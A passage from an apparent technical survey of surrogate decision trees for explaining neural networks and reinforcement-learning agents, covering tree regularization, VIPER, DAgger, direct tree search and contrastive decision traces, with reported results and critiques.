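Only the sepsis trees are clearly short enough to be useful. The 2017 paper treated paths of up to 25 tests as short enough to follow by hand, but the 2021 paper says that following more than 20 would be extremely laborious for a person, if not impossible. On the speech task, the penalty could reduce the path length only from 60 to 30 before performance fell too far.

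The fidelity figures also need a baseline. The 2021 paper prints a tree for death within 90 days of sepsis, and the counts at its root show that the network gave the same output for 94% of patient-hours. The reported fidelity for that outcome is 88%. A tree with no tests, which always gives the same output, might have matched the network just as well, though the two percentages aren't strictly comparable because they seem to come from networks of different sizes.

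On an artificial task, a strong penalty made the network simpler than the task itself. The correct output was "yes" only when a hidden process was in its first state and the first of 14 visible features was on. With a weak penalty, the tree needed nine tests. With a strong one, it needed three, and it output "yes" when features 1 and 4 were on and feature 5 was off. This tree recovers the true process only in part, although Wu and colleagues write that it recovers it. In the first hidden state, feature 4 is on just half the time, so the tree misses half of the true "yes" cases. Every leaf of the tree is pure on the 5,000 training steps, which means the network gave the same wrong answers and the tree describes it very well.

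### A separate tree for each region

One small tree may be too restrictive for a network that must treat different groups differently. In *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks*, Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019) let experts divide the inputs into regions, such as patients with mild and severe organ failure, and train the network to behave like a small tree in each.

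Adding up the regions' path lengths works badly. Suppose the average path is 2 tests in one region and 10 in another. Training can lower the sum by 2 just by giving everyone in the first region the same output, and in experiments the simpler region often collapsed in this way. Wu and colleagues instead penalise only the most complex region:

$$\Omega_{\text{regional}}(\theta) = \max_{r}\ \Omega_r(\theta),$$

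where $\Omega_r$ is the average path length in region $r$. This leaves the simple region alone, but training took about nine times as many passes through the data, because two regions would take turns being the most complex. The final version uses sparsemax, a function that spreads the penalty over the few most complex regions and ignores the rest. For path lengths of 6, 5.5 and 2, it gives weights of 0.75, 0.25 and 0.

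The table shows results on an artificial task with five regions, 250 noisy training points and 5,000 test points.

| Penalty | Test accuracy | Average path length within regions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 17.9 |
| One tree for all inputs | 84.5% | 6.3 |
| Sum over regions | 91.7% | 10.1 |
| Most complex region only | 92.9% | 8.1 |
| Sparsemax | 93.1% | 8.2 |

Here the penalty raised accuracy because it stopped the network from fitting the noise. The regions also appear to match the five pieces used to build the true border, which gave the regional versions a large advantage that they will seldom have on real data.

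On six real datasets, the regional trees agreed with their networks on 88% to 91% of cases. An HIV specialist compared two trees for high-risk patients, one extracted from a regional network and one grown directly from those patients' records. He preferred the extracted tree because its tests made more use of the virus's genetics. This is one doctor's opinion of one pair of trees, but comparing against a directly grown tree is the right test, since growing one would be much less work.

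The 2019 paper also reports that repeated runs of the original method often gave different results, and that the estimator's accuracy depended heavily on settings such as the learning rate. This was partly because the tree-growing software made random choices, so one network could yield trees of different sizes. Making those choices deterministic cut the estimator's mean squared error from 0.116 to 0.024. In a separate comparison, blending recent sets of weights to make extra training examples cut the error from 0.069 to 0.015.

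### Penalties that straighten the network's borders

Training can also encourage tree-like behaviour without growing any trees. A neuron in the first layer computes a weighted sum of the features, and the weights determine the direction of its border. With weights of 0.7 on income and −0.7 on debt, the border is a diagonal, which a tree can only approximate in steps. Changing the weights to 1 on income and 0 on debt makes the border a single income threshold, which a tree can reproduce with one test.

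Schaaf, Huber and Maucher (2019), in *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization*, use this idea. For the weight matrix $W_l$ of each layer, their penalty is

$$\lambda_1 \sum_l \lVert W_l \rVert_1 + \lambda_{\text{orth}} \sum_l \lVert W_l^{\top} W_l - I \rVert_1 ,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of a matrix's entries. The first term pushes most weights towards zero, so that each neuron depends on few inputs. The second pushes the neurons' weight lists towards being perpendicular, so that they don't all settle on the same feature. The geometric argument is exact only for the first layer, because later layers combine the outputs of neurons rather than named features.

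Schaaf and colleagues chose the penalty strength that gave the shortest paths without reducing performance, then measured fidelity over five random splits of the data.

| Dataset | No penalty | L1 only | L1 and orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy parabola (artificial) | 96% | 97% | 95% |
| Breast cancer | 93% | 93% | 95% |
| Diabetes diagnosis | 86% | 87% | 90% |
| Titanic survival | 89% | 93% | 94% |
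| Income above $50,000 | 94% | 95% | 95% |
| Hospital readmission | 81% | not reported | 92% |

The gain was large for hospital readmission and small elsewhere, though the trees also became shorter. The penalty didn't help on the parabola, which has only two features and a curved border.

Schaaf and colleagues also tried tree regularization, but got usable results on only three of their eight datasets. On those three, it took 30 to 70 times as long as their own penalty. Wu and colleagues had reported that tree regularization took less than twice as long to train as L2, but they measured this on a large speech dataset, where training the main network probably takes most of the time. For a small table of named features, Schaaf and colleagues' simpler penalty is the better first choice.

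A stronger penalty raised fidelity but could make the result less repeatable. Schaaf and colleagues trained ten networks from different random starting weights, extracted a tree from each, and counted the test cases on which all ten trees agreed. On the Titanic data, as the average path fell from 7.9 tests to 2.4, fidelity rose from 91% to 98%, but agreement among the ten trees fell from 100% to 70%. Each tree described its own network well, but the networks had learned different simple rules. This pattern didn't hold on every dataset. On Wu and colleagues' artificial task, a strong penalty gave the same tree in seven of ten runs, while a weak one gave trees of widely varying shapes.

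### Rewarding agreement

Tree regularization penalises the size of the tree. Another approach is to fix the size and penalise disagreement between the tree and the network. *Game-Theoretic Interpretability for Temporal Modeling* (Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) sets this up as a co-operative game between a predictor, which can be any network, and an explainer, which has to be simple. Training rewards both for agreeing, and also rewards the predictor for accuracy.

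Since no simple model could agree with a good network everywhere, each explainer covers only a neighbourhood $B_i$ of similar inputs around example $i$. The shared loss is

$$\sum_i \left[\mathcal{L}\big(f(x_i), y_i\big) + \frac{\lambda}{|B_i|} \sum_{x \in B_i} d\big(f(x), g_i(x)\big)\right],$$

where $g_i$ is the explainer that best fits the network in that neighbourhood and $d$ measures disagreement. Training alternates between refitting the explainers to the network and updating the network with the explainers held fixed. A fixed explainer just supplies a target number for each input, so it doesn't matter that trees have no gradient, and the method needs no estimator.

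The first experiments used linear explainers. On vibration data from machine bearings, Lee and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty:

| Penalty strength $\lambda$ | Prediction error (× 0.01) | Disagreement with explainer (× 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.14 | 4.20 |
| 0.1 | 8.06 | 4.18 |
| 1 | 8.31 | 3.43 |
| 10 | 9.28 | 1.13 |
| Linear model alone | 9.83 | 0 |

At $\lambda = 1$, disagreement falls by 18% and error rises by 2%, a trade-off many users would accept. At $\lambda = 10$, disagreement falls by 73%, but the network loses about two thirds of its advantage over the plain linear model.

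Lee, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Functional Transparency for Structured Data*, used trees to explain a network that predicts 12 kinds of toxicity in 7,831 molecules. The network worked on each molecule's graph of atoms and bonds, while the trees tested for named chemical fragments. With the penalty, the network's AUC rose from 0.815 to 0.826. Agreement, measured by how often the tree and network ranked a pair of molecules in the same order, rose from 0.922 to 0.967 over the test set. A hard limit on disagreement in every neighbourhood cut the AUC to 0.744 and produced hardly any more agreement than the soft penalty, probably because a few molecules need a complicated rule and the hard limit applies to them too.

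### Simple only where it is measured

Training with a penalty produces a different network from ordinary training. That doesn't matter to a developer who deploys the penalised network, because the tree then describes the system in use. The loss in performance is also often acceptable, at least for mild penalties. It is harder to establish whether the network has become simple, since it could have a low penalty without being simple.

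The toxicity experiment has a gap of this kind. A tree of depth $k$ has up to $2^k$ leaves, so it may be able to match any network perfectly on $2^k$ molecules by giving each one its own leaf. A neighbourhood therefore needs at least $2^k + 1$ members before the penalty is certain to have any effect. About 40% of the molecules had neighbourhoods of two or fewer, where a tree with a single test can match the network, so the penalty put little or no pressure on the network there, however complicated its behaviour.

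Tree regularization has a different gap because its loss contains no term for fidelity. If the network's behaviour is too intricate for the tree to copy, pruning can remove the branches that failed to match it, which shortens the average path. In principle, a network could therefore lower its penalty by becoming harder to describe. The tree can also miss special treatment of small groups. In the 2021 paper's real-data experiments, each leaf had to contain at least 1,000 training examples, or about 1% of the sepsis data, so a smaller group could not have its own leaf. The reported fidelities of 81% to 93% suggest that neither problem occurred on a large scale, but they were measured on held-out patients from the same databases. Path length should always be reported with fidelity, and fidelity should also be tested on inputs from another source.

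If the tree matched the network perfectly, the network would be unnecessary, which is Rudin's objection. Wu and colleagues accept this and say they don't want perfect fidelity. They want the network to depart from the tree on difficult cases, where the network's extra flexibility is useful, but the tree then fails to explain those cases. They propose running both models and taking extra care whenever the two disagree, which at 89% fidelity means about one case in nine.

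It may be better to use the network only to produce the tree, and then discard the network. On one sepsis task, trees extracted from penalised networks predicted better than trees of similar path length grown directly from the records. Where that holds, the hospital can use the tree, which people can read.

### Putting the explanation inside the decision

In all these methods, the tree is separate from the finished network, so deleting it would not change the network's outputs. Neural-backed trees instead make the tree the network's last stage. CW-Net (concept-wrapper network) does something similar for a self-driving car, using named concepts rather than a tree.

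In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) modified a planner trained on 80 hours of expert driving. The original planner generates several candidate paths, scores each by how closely it resembles human driving, and picks the one with the best score. They replaced the final scoring layer with two new layers. The first turns the network's internal description of each path into scores for concepts such as "close to another vehicle" or "approaching stopped vehicle". The second ranks the paths using only those scores. They trained the first layer on labelled driving scenes and the second to reproduce the original planner's choices, and left the rest of the network unchanged.

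In simulation, every driving measure stayed within 1% of the original. The concepts were much less reliable. Their average precision was 23%, so the network was usually wrong when it marked a concept as present. The planner probably still drives equally well because each concept score can carry other useful information, which the ranking layer uses whatever the concept is called. The scores do cause the car's choice of path, but their names may not describe what they measure.

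Kenny and colleagues then tested CW-Net in a real car on a closed course or private lot, with a safety driver:

- **Parked cars.** The car kept stopping just before a passenger pick-up zone, and the driver assumed the zone was the reason. The display showed "close to another vehicle". When the driver moved the car away from some parked vehicles, that score fell and the car set off.
- **A traffic cone.** The car kept stopping beside a cone, while the display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no vehicle ahead. The team removed the cone, and the car stopped in the same place with a similar pattern of scores.
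- **A cyclist.** The car always stopped safely, but the "close to cyclist" score stayed below 1%. The driver became more cautious and began engaging self-driving mode at lower speeds. Later analysis showed that the planner had no suitable input features for cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit the rider. A separate rule-based safety system had stopped the car.

The cone test is the most convincing because the team changed the suspected cause and the behaviour stayed the same. It rules out the cone as the cause, but doesn't prove that the planner mistook something else for a vehicle. The cyclist test shows that a warning can be useful when it contradicts good behaviour. It also shows a limit of built-in explanations, since the concept scores could not explain a stop caused by another part of the car.

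In an online study, 120 people saw reconstructions of the three situations and rated their agreement with the driver's first, mistaken belief. Those who saw CW-Net's explanations rated it 3.37 on average, compared with 5.46 for those who saw generic explanations. CW-Net's explanations helped people give up a wrong belief, but the study didn't test whether they could predict what the car would do in a new situation, which a safety driver needs to do.

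## Copying an agent that acts over many steps

The planner in a self-driving car makes a long series of choices, and each choice affects the situation in which it makes the next, whereas a lender's model handles each applicant separately. If a surrogate tree replaces the planner, one early mistake can lead the car into a situation that the tree's training data never covered.

### States, actions and rewards

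Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the standard terms. At each step, an agent observes a state, which is a list of features, and chooses an action. The environment then moves the agent to a new state and gives it a numerical reward. In the pole-balancing task, the state contains the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and turning speed. The actions are pushing the cart left or right, and the reward is 1 for every step that the pole stays up.

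An agent's policy is the rule that gives its action in each state. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy, usually a neural network, to collect as much total reward as possible. A decision tree can also be a policy, with an action in each leaf. When a tree copies a trained network, the network is called the teacher.

The Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected total reward if the teacher takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy. The value $V(s)$ is the expected total reward if the teacher follows its policy from $s$ onward. Suppose the pole is tipping to the right. A push to the right might keep it up for another 150 steps, while a push to the left would let it fall after three. The two Q-values are then 150 and 3, and $V(s)$ is 150 if the teacher pushes right.

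### How small errors grow

The obvious way to copy a teacher is to record its states and actions and fit a tree to them. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain that this can fail because the copy's mistakes affect which states it reaches later. A copy that chooses the wrong action in a share $\epsilon$ of the states the teacher visits can make up to about $H^2\epsilon$ mistakes when it acts by itself for $H$ steps. It would make only $H\epsilon$ if its mistakes didn't affect later states.

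The square appears because a mistake can lead to states that the teacher never visited, where the copy has no examples to follow. Suppose a tree matches its teacher on 99.9% of the teacher's states, but gets every action wrong after its first mistake. It will make about 5 mistakes on average in a run of 100 steps, compared with 0.1 if mistakes didn't lead to more mistakes. In a run of 200 steps, it will make about 19, almost four times as many.

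Ross and colleagues saw this happen in two video games, using simple linear controllers rather than trees. In a kart-racing game, a controller trained on a human driver's laps kept falling off the track, and training on more laps didn't help. The human's laps were much alike and rarely showed how to recover from a bad position. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The controller often left Mario pressed against an obstacle, and the training examples didn't show how to get away.

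### DAgger

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation), which collects examples in the states that the copy itself reaches:

1. Let the expert act, record its states and actions, and fit a first policy to them.
2. Let the current policy act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action it would take in each of those states.
4. Add these examples to all the earlier ones, and fit a new policy to the whole set.
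5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the policy that does best in validation.

Labeling the states in step 3 would be tedious for a human, but a trained network can label any number of them. DAgger therefore suits surrogate trees well, although it needs a simulator or another safe place for a poor policy to act. After 15 rounds of training with one lap each, DAgger produced a controller for the kart game that never fell off the track.

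Ross and colleagues also proved that, apart from a constant, the resulting policy's total loss exceeds the expert's by at most $uH\epsilon$. Here $\epsilon$ is the error of the best available policy on all the collected states, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and the bound grows only in proportion to $H$. If a single mistake can end the run, $u$ can be as large as $H$, and the bound again grows with $H^2$.

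Either quantity may be large for a surrogate tree. A small tree may be unable to match the teacher across all the collected states, and then $\epsilon$ stays large however many rounds DAgger runs. The proof also requires a smooth, bowl-shaped loss function, which trees don't have.

### VIPER

DAgger treats every disagreement with the teacher as equally bad. When the pole is upright, pushing the wrong way for one step hardly matters, but when it is about to fall, the same mistake ends the run. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, use the teacher's Q-values to tell these states apart. Their algorithm, VIPER, collects states as DAgger does, but gives each one a weight:

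$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a).$$

The weight is the reward the agent would lose by taking the worst possible action if the teacher took over again afterwards. It is 150 − 3 = 147 for the tipping pole and 1 for an upright pole with Q-values of 150 and 149.

Before fitting each tree, VIPER samples a new training set from the collected states, drawing each state with probability proportional to its weight. The tipping state is therefore 147 times as likely to be drawn as the upright one. VIPER then grows an ordinary tree on this set with CART, lets the tree act to collect more states, and repeats. At the end, it keeps the tree that did best in validation.

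VIPER weights each state using the teacher's Q-values, which some networks compute directly. For networks that output only action probabilities, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of each probability instead. The weight then depends on how much more probable one action is than another, which may differ from how much a mistake would reduce the total reward. An auditor who can see only the chosen actions can run DAgger but not VIPER.

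### A near-perfect copy that earns nothing

The VIPER paper includes a constructed example in which agreement and reward give opposite rankings. In a version with specific numbers, an agent starts at position 0 in a row that runs from −9 to 9. At position −8, it can step down to a goal worth 30. Position 9 is worth 29.5, and position −9 is worth nothing. The teacher walks left to −8 and steps down.

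Suppose the copy is limited to a single leaf, so it must choose the same direction everywhere. "Always left" agrees with the teacher at every position it visits except −8, where it walks past the goal and earns 0. "Always right" disagrees at every position until it reaches 9, where it earns 29.5. Choosing the policy with fewer disagreements would therefore select "always left", even though it earns less.

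Bastani and colleagues show that a different score gets the ranking right. For a tree $T$,

$$\text{reward lost} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \Big(V(s_t) - Q\big(s_t, T(s_t)\big)\Big)\right],$$

where the sum runs over the states that the tree itself visits. This is exactly how much less the tree earns than its teacher. It charges "always left" 30 for its single error, and "always right" only 0.5 for all of its errors together.

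But VIPER's weight differs from this score because it uses the worst possible action instead of the one the tree takes, which makes it an upper limit on the loss. In the constructed example, trying to move in an unavailable direction ends the run with no reward. The worst action therefore reduces the reward by 30 at nearly every position, so the weights are nearly all equal and VIPER would still choose "always left". The example is a good argument for scoring by lost reward, but not for VIPER's particular weights.

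### VIPER's results

In practice, the weights helped a great deal. Bastani and colleagues copied a network that wins every point in the Atari game Pong, for a perfect score of 21. The network used the screen image, while the trees used named quantities such as the position and speed of the ball. The table shows the total number of nodes in the smallest tree that reached each score.

| Pong score | VIPER | DAgger |
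|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 nodes | 127 nodes |
| 20 | 127 nodes | 3,459 nodes |
| 21 (perfect) | 769 nodes | 7,967 nodes |

A perfect score took six times as many nodes as a score of 20. The perfect tree has 384 internal nodes, so a person could follow one decision but would struggle to understand the whole policy. Size also depends heavily on the task. For pole balancing, a tree with a single test earned the maximum reward. For half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, VIPER's tree had 9,757 nodes and earned a reward of 4,014, compared with 4,189 for its teacher.

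Trees are the most common form of surrogate in this field. Of the 34 studies that Saulières lists as fitting a readable surrogate to an agent's policy, 17 used trees, though the survey covers papers only up to 2024. Only one of the 17, published by Milani, Zhang and others in 2022, deals with several agents acting together. In that setting, the best action for one agent depends on what the others do, so a tree copied from one agent alone may work badly alongside the other trees. The study's method, MAVIPER, grows all the agents' trees together and uses the partly built trees to predict how the other agents will act.

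### Proving things about the tree

Bastani and colleagues wanted small trees mainly because software can check them. Each leaf of an ordinary tree covers a box of states. To find out how much a state can change before the tree's action changes, a program only has to find the nearest box with a different action. This took just under 2.9 seconds per state for the 769-node Pong tree and 36 to 40 seconds for the 7,967-node DAgger tree.

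Bastani and colleagues ran a similar check on a neural network with Reluplex, a tool designed for networks. The check took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds for four states and was unfinished after an hour for the fifth. They had trained this network separately on the named quantities, and it was not the tree's teacher, so the times compare how hard it is to check two kinds of model, rather than a tree and the network it copies.

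Proving that a policy never loses requires a full description of the game, which wasn't available for Atari Pong. "Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction" therefore uses a simpler version in which a wall replaces the opponent. VIPER's tree for this game had 31 nodes and kept the ball in play for the maximum 250 steps in all 50 test games. But a solver found that the tree could lose when the ball started near the edge of the screen, because the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. Fifty perfect games only rule out a failure rate above about 6% with 95% confidence, so testing can easily miss a rare failure like this.

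Adding one test at the top of the tree or making the paddle slightly longer fixed the problem. With either change, the solver proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses.

The teacher network handled the same starting position correctly, so the fault came from the copying. Bastani and colleagues could not rule out other faults in the network, but someone who read the tree to find the network's weaknesses would have reported one it didn't have. The proof covers only the tree's actions, so it doesn't carry over to the network. An auditor who finds a fault in a tree should run the teacher from the same starting position, which usually takes seconds.

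### Optimising the tree without a teacher

If the tree will replace the network, a strategy simple enough for a tree of that size may work better than a poor imitation of a complicated one.

Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, search directly for the tree of a given size that earns the most reward. They let $x_{s,a}$ be the expected number of times that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits counting for slightly less. The search maximises

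$$\sum_{s,a} x_{s,a}\, r(s,a),$$

where $r(s,a)$ is the average reward for that action in that state. One set of constraints makes the visits consistent, so that an agent can leave a state only as often as it starts there or arrives from elsewhere. Another set makes $x_{s,a}$ zero unless the tree chooses $a$ in state $s$. A general-purpose solver then chooses the tests, the leaves' actions and the visit counts together. If it has enough time, it also proves that no tree of that size does better.

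Vos and Verwer tried this on 13 small problems, with trees of at most seven internal nodes. They gave VIPER a perfect teacher and the same size limit. The scores below are scaled so that random actions score 0 and the best possible policy, with no size limit, scores 1.

| Problem | States | VIPER | Direct search (2 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackjack | 533 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen lake, 12 × 12 | 144 | 0.19 | 0.68 |
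| Either-or rule (XOR) | 200 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Tiger chasing an antelope | 626 | −0.10 | 0.52 |
| Tic-tac-toe, random opponent | 2,424 | 0.80 | 0.43 |

Direct search came close to the best possible policy on 8 of the 13 problems, scoring at least 0.92 on each. VIPER scored that well on four. Vos and Verwer attribute VIPER's lower scores to imitation, but its failure on the XOR problem has a different cause. A tree with seven internal nodes can express the perfect policy there, so VIPER's tree could have copied its teacher exactly. It didn't because CART chooses one split at a time and, as in the earlier example of the guarantor and the house, no single split looks useful.

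The frozen lake is better evidence against imitation. The agent must cross a slippery grid without falling into holes. The teacher often goes through the right side of the grid, and VIPER used some of the tree's few leaves to copy the teacher's moves there. The small tree could never reach that side, so those leaves were wasted and it fell into holes on the left. Letting the tree act doesn't fully prevent this, because VIPER keeps every state from the early rounds, including those that only the teacher reached. Its Q-values also score each action as if the teacher will take over afterwards, so a route can score well even when the tree can't complete it.

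Topin, Milani and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Bounding MDPs*, reach a similar result by changing the task the agent learns. Their agent receives only a lower and an upper limit for each feature of the state. At every turn it can either test whether a feature is above some value, for a small penalty, or take a real action. Each test narrows the limits, and each real action resets them. Because the agent's choices depend only on the test results since the last reset, its policy is exactly a decision tree. A neural network can therefore learn the policy by ordinary reinforcement learning, and a program can then write out the equivalent tree by following every possible test result.

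A test of the method, called CUSTARD, on a three-lane road shows why a small tree may need its own strategy. The first lane gives 10% less reward per unit of distance, but each pothole in the other two lanes subtracts 5 from the reward. A teacher with data on every pothole switches lanes to avoid them. A tree too small to store their positions does better by staying in the first lane, and CUSTARD produced a tree that did so when the size limit was tight. VIPER still trained its tree to copy the lane changes, and the tree hit potholes.

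Vos and Verwer's direct search needs the exact probability of every move between states, whereas VIPER needs only a simulator. The search also slows down as the number of states grows, which is probably why it did worse than VIPER at tic-tac-toe. *SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025) breaks the search into rounds. Each round calculates how valuable every state is under the current tree and how often the tree visits it, then finds the best new tree with those numbers held fixed.

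SPOT can run on larger problems, but it doesn't always find a good tree. On a model of a wireless network with 6,825 states, it scored 0.997 in an hour, compared with 0.987 for Vos and Verwer's method. On another network problem, with 7,958 states, neither method did noticeably better than random actions. Xiong and colleagues report a largest improvement of about 1,200%, from 0.05 to 0.64, but SPOT achieved it only when it started from a tree that the older method had found. All of these problems are tiny compared with driving a car, where nobody can list the states.

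### Recent comparisons

VIPER is still a standard baseline. *DiPRL* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) compares it with its own method, which learns short programs of if-else rules without a teacher. The method starts with a blend of programs of different lengths so that it can train them by gradient descent, then gradually shifts the blend towards a single program. Higher scores are better in every row.

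| Task | Teacher network | VIPER | DiPRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Swinging up a two-part pendulum | −62.6 | −67.8 | −79.9 |
| Driving a weak car up a hill | −98.6 | −97.1 | −110.8 |
| DoorKey (fetch a key, open a door, reach a goal) | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 283 | 164 | 260 |

VIPER fell far behind its teacher on the last two tasks, but beat DiPRL on the pendulum and the car. Both methods had a depth limit of six, which favours DiPRL because its tests use weighted sums of features, while VIPER's compare one feature with a threshold. VIPER's trees also learned from only 100,000 sampled steps. In Garrido-Merchán's similar key-and-door game, VIPER matched its teacher only when it had suitable features. The DoorKey result is therefore weak evidence that imitation itself is the problem.

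A large tree can also be pruned into a smaller one. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) copies networks into trees of up to 1,024 leaves and then removes branches. The paper's best method counts how often the policy visits each node, removes a batch of the least-visited ones, and runs the policy again. If the reward falls too far, the method restores the batch and tries removing half of it. This protects rarely used branches that prevent a crash.

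On one spacecraft-landing task, the tree earned a reward of 237 with 1,024 leaves and 206 with 32, compared with 262 for its teacher. Between those sizes, the reward fell as low as 137, at around 120 leaves. Rewards varied widely between landings, with standard deviations from 91 to 164, so some of the differences between tree sizes may be due to chance. Pruning can't restore what the original tree failed to learn from its teacher. On half-cheetah, the tree earned 5,023 before pruning, while its teacher earned 8,898.

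### Matching reward or matching actions

Some of these trees scored higher than their teachers, which is useful to anyone who wants to run the tree itself. In Hu and colleagues' tests, a VIPER tree that steered a simulated four-legged robot to random goals scored 329, while its teacher scored 174. In Ringer and Tokic's tests, a spacecraft-landing tree scored 233 and its teacher 149. A perfect copy would score the same as its teacher, so a tree that reliably scores much higher must choose different actions in states that affect the score, and it is wrong as an explanation of the teacher in those states.

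The constructed example shows that earning reward and describing the teacher can be very different aims. The teacher walks left almost everywhere, so "always left" is a good description of it, but that rule earns nothing. "Always right" earns 29.5 out of 30 and describes the teacher very badly.

Direct search uses no teacher. Its trees show that a simple policy can perform the task, which supports Rudin's case for replacing black boxes, but they contain no information about any particular network. Topin and colleagues consider it an advantage that their trees leave out behaviour that comes only from an expert's "intricacy". But if the expert is a network that will stay in use, an auditor needs to know about that behaviour.

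The aim also affects which states the tree should learn from. DAgger adds the states that the tree reaches through its own mistakes, because a tree in control has to recover from them. A tree that only explains the teacher never takes control, so its errors don't compound. The teacher's own runs are then the natural source of states, because other states use up nodes on situations that the teacher may never meet. Those other states are useful if the auditor wants to know how the teacher would respond after an unexpected disturbance.

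VIPER's weights have a similar drawback for an auditor, because they measure importance only by the teacher's reward. Suppose a delivery robot always takes a route past a school, although another route is equally fast. If its reward depends only on speed, the weight at the junction is close to zero, so the choice has almost no effect on the tree VIPER builds. An auditor could give every state the same weight, or raise the weights of states that matter for reasons outside the reward. Similarly, the auditor could prune a branch only if the tree still agrees closely with the teacher without it, regardless of the effect on reward.

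Even when a tree is meant only to explain an agent, letting the tree act and measuring its reward is useful, because the tree can agree with the agent in most states and still err in the few where a mistake greatly reduces the reward. In the earlier pole-balancing comparison, two trees with similar agreement rates received very different rewards.

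## Explaining a single action with the tree

A reward or an agreement rate summarises many decisions, but people often want to know about just one, such as why a car has stopped. Any surrogate tree, including those grown by VIPER, provides a decision trace for this purpose, which is the sequence of tests that leads from one input to one action in the tree. A trace always describes the tree correctly, but each one has to be checked to see whether it also describes the agent correctly.

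### Following one state through the tree

Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree with seven nodes in total from their pole-balancing controller. It pushes the cart right exactly when

$$\text{pole velocity} \ge -0.286 \quad\text{and}\quad \text{pole angle} \ge -0.071,$$

and otherwise pushes it left. Pole velocity is the pole's turning speed, and negative numbers mean left. The tree therefore pushes left only if the pole leans left by more than about four degrees or is turning left fairly fast.

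Suppose the pole leans slightly right, with an angle of 0.03, and is turning slowly left, with a velocity of −0.15. Both values are above their thresholds, so the tree outputs "push right". The trace consists of those two tests.

A path through a tree can be longer than it needs to be. A seven-node tree has three tests, but this rule needs only two, so one test never affects the action. If a path tests the same feature twice, as in "angle at least −0.2" and then "angle at least −0.071", only the stricter test matters. A feature can also be dropped if the tree would give the same action whatever its value. State and colleagues describe the result of dropping such features as a sufficient reason, meaning a minimal set of feature values that fixes the tree's output regardless of the others.

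Some actions have more than one sufficient reason. If the velocity is −0.5 and the angle is −0.1, the state fails both tests, and either failure alone is enough for a push to the left. A tree can test either variable first, and its explanation for this push will include only that variable. Both orders produce the same output for every input, so the order of the tests is not evidence of the order in which the controller uses the variables. A complete explanation would list both reasons.

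### The nearest change

A trace is more informative when it includes the smallest change that would have led to a different action. A program can find this change by locating the nearest box with a different action, as in the Pong example.

In the first example, the tree would push left instead if the velocity fell by just over 0.136 or the angle by just over 0.101. The change in angle is the smaller number, but velocity runs from −2 to 2 and angle only from −0.5 to 0.5, so the changes are 3.4% and 10.1% of their ranges. On that scale velocity is closer to its threshold, and the explanation becomes "the tree would have pushed left if the pole had been turning left at more than 0.286". The builder should state which scale was used, because it determines which feature the explanation names.

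### Checking the trace against the agent

Three checks show whether the trace also describes the agent:

1. **Run the agent on the original state.** If the controller pushes left where the tree pushes right, the trace explains an action that the controller didn't take, and it should be discarded.
2. **Measure fidelity in the leaf.** The rule ignores the cart's position and speed. If the controller often pushes left in states that satisfy both conditions, then something missing from the trace matters too.
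3. **Run the agent on the changed state.** Lower the velocity to −0.29, keep everything else the same, and see whether the controller now pushes left. If it doesn't, −0.286 is a threshold in the tree but not in the controller.

When the third check fails, a few more queries can find the controller's own threshold. If the controller pushes right at a velocity of −0.15 and left at −2, repeatedly halving the interval will find a point where it switches, to within 0.002, in ten queries. The changed state must also be one that could occur.

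Bastani and colleagues don't report the controller's action in individual states, so this example illustrates the procedure without confirming the explanation. The rule warrants caution because the seven-node tree earned a reward of 152.3, well below the controller's 200, and even the 31-node tree described earlier disagreed with the controller in more than 10% of test states. The rule is also lopsided, since it pushes right when the pole is upright and still. Bastani and colleagues attribute this to the cart's tendency to move left at the start, which meant that states with the cart moving right were relatively unexplored. A trace for a cart moving right may therefore rest on few relevant examples, even if its leaf contains many examples overall.

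### Why this and not that

People who ask why an applicant was refused usually want to know why she wasn't approved. LORE, a method Riccardo Guidotti and others published in 2019, fits a local surrogate tree to made-up inputs similar to the applicant's and uses it to answer both questions. The applicant's path through the tree gives a factual rule, which explains the refusal. Paths to leaves that output "approve" give contrastive rules, which describe what would have to be different for her to be approved.

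Some contrastive rules are useless to the person who receives them because they require impossible changes, such as becoming younger or changing one's birthplace. REASONX, the 2026 system by State and colleagues, lets the user rule out such answers. It turns every path of a tree into a set of linear inequalities, adds the user's conditions (for example, that age may not decrease), and searches for the nearest point that meets those conditions and has a different output. The user can also leave some features unspecified to ask about a group, such as everyone with a given income.

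One of their examples uses a small tree that predicts whether a person in US census data earns more than $50,000. It predicted that a 61-year-old man didn't. Under the contrastive rules, changing that prediction required a capital gain between 5,095.5 and 5,316.5 or above 7,055.5, with his sex, race and type of employer fixed and his age and education not allowed to fall. A gain of 6,000 apparently wouldn't change the prediction, which is hard to justify as a fact about incomes and looks like an accident of the training data. In a second tree, grown from the other half of the data, the lower limit was 5,119, so someone who had aimed for a gain of 5,100 based on the first tree would have fallen short.

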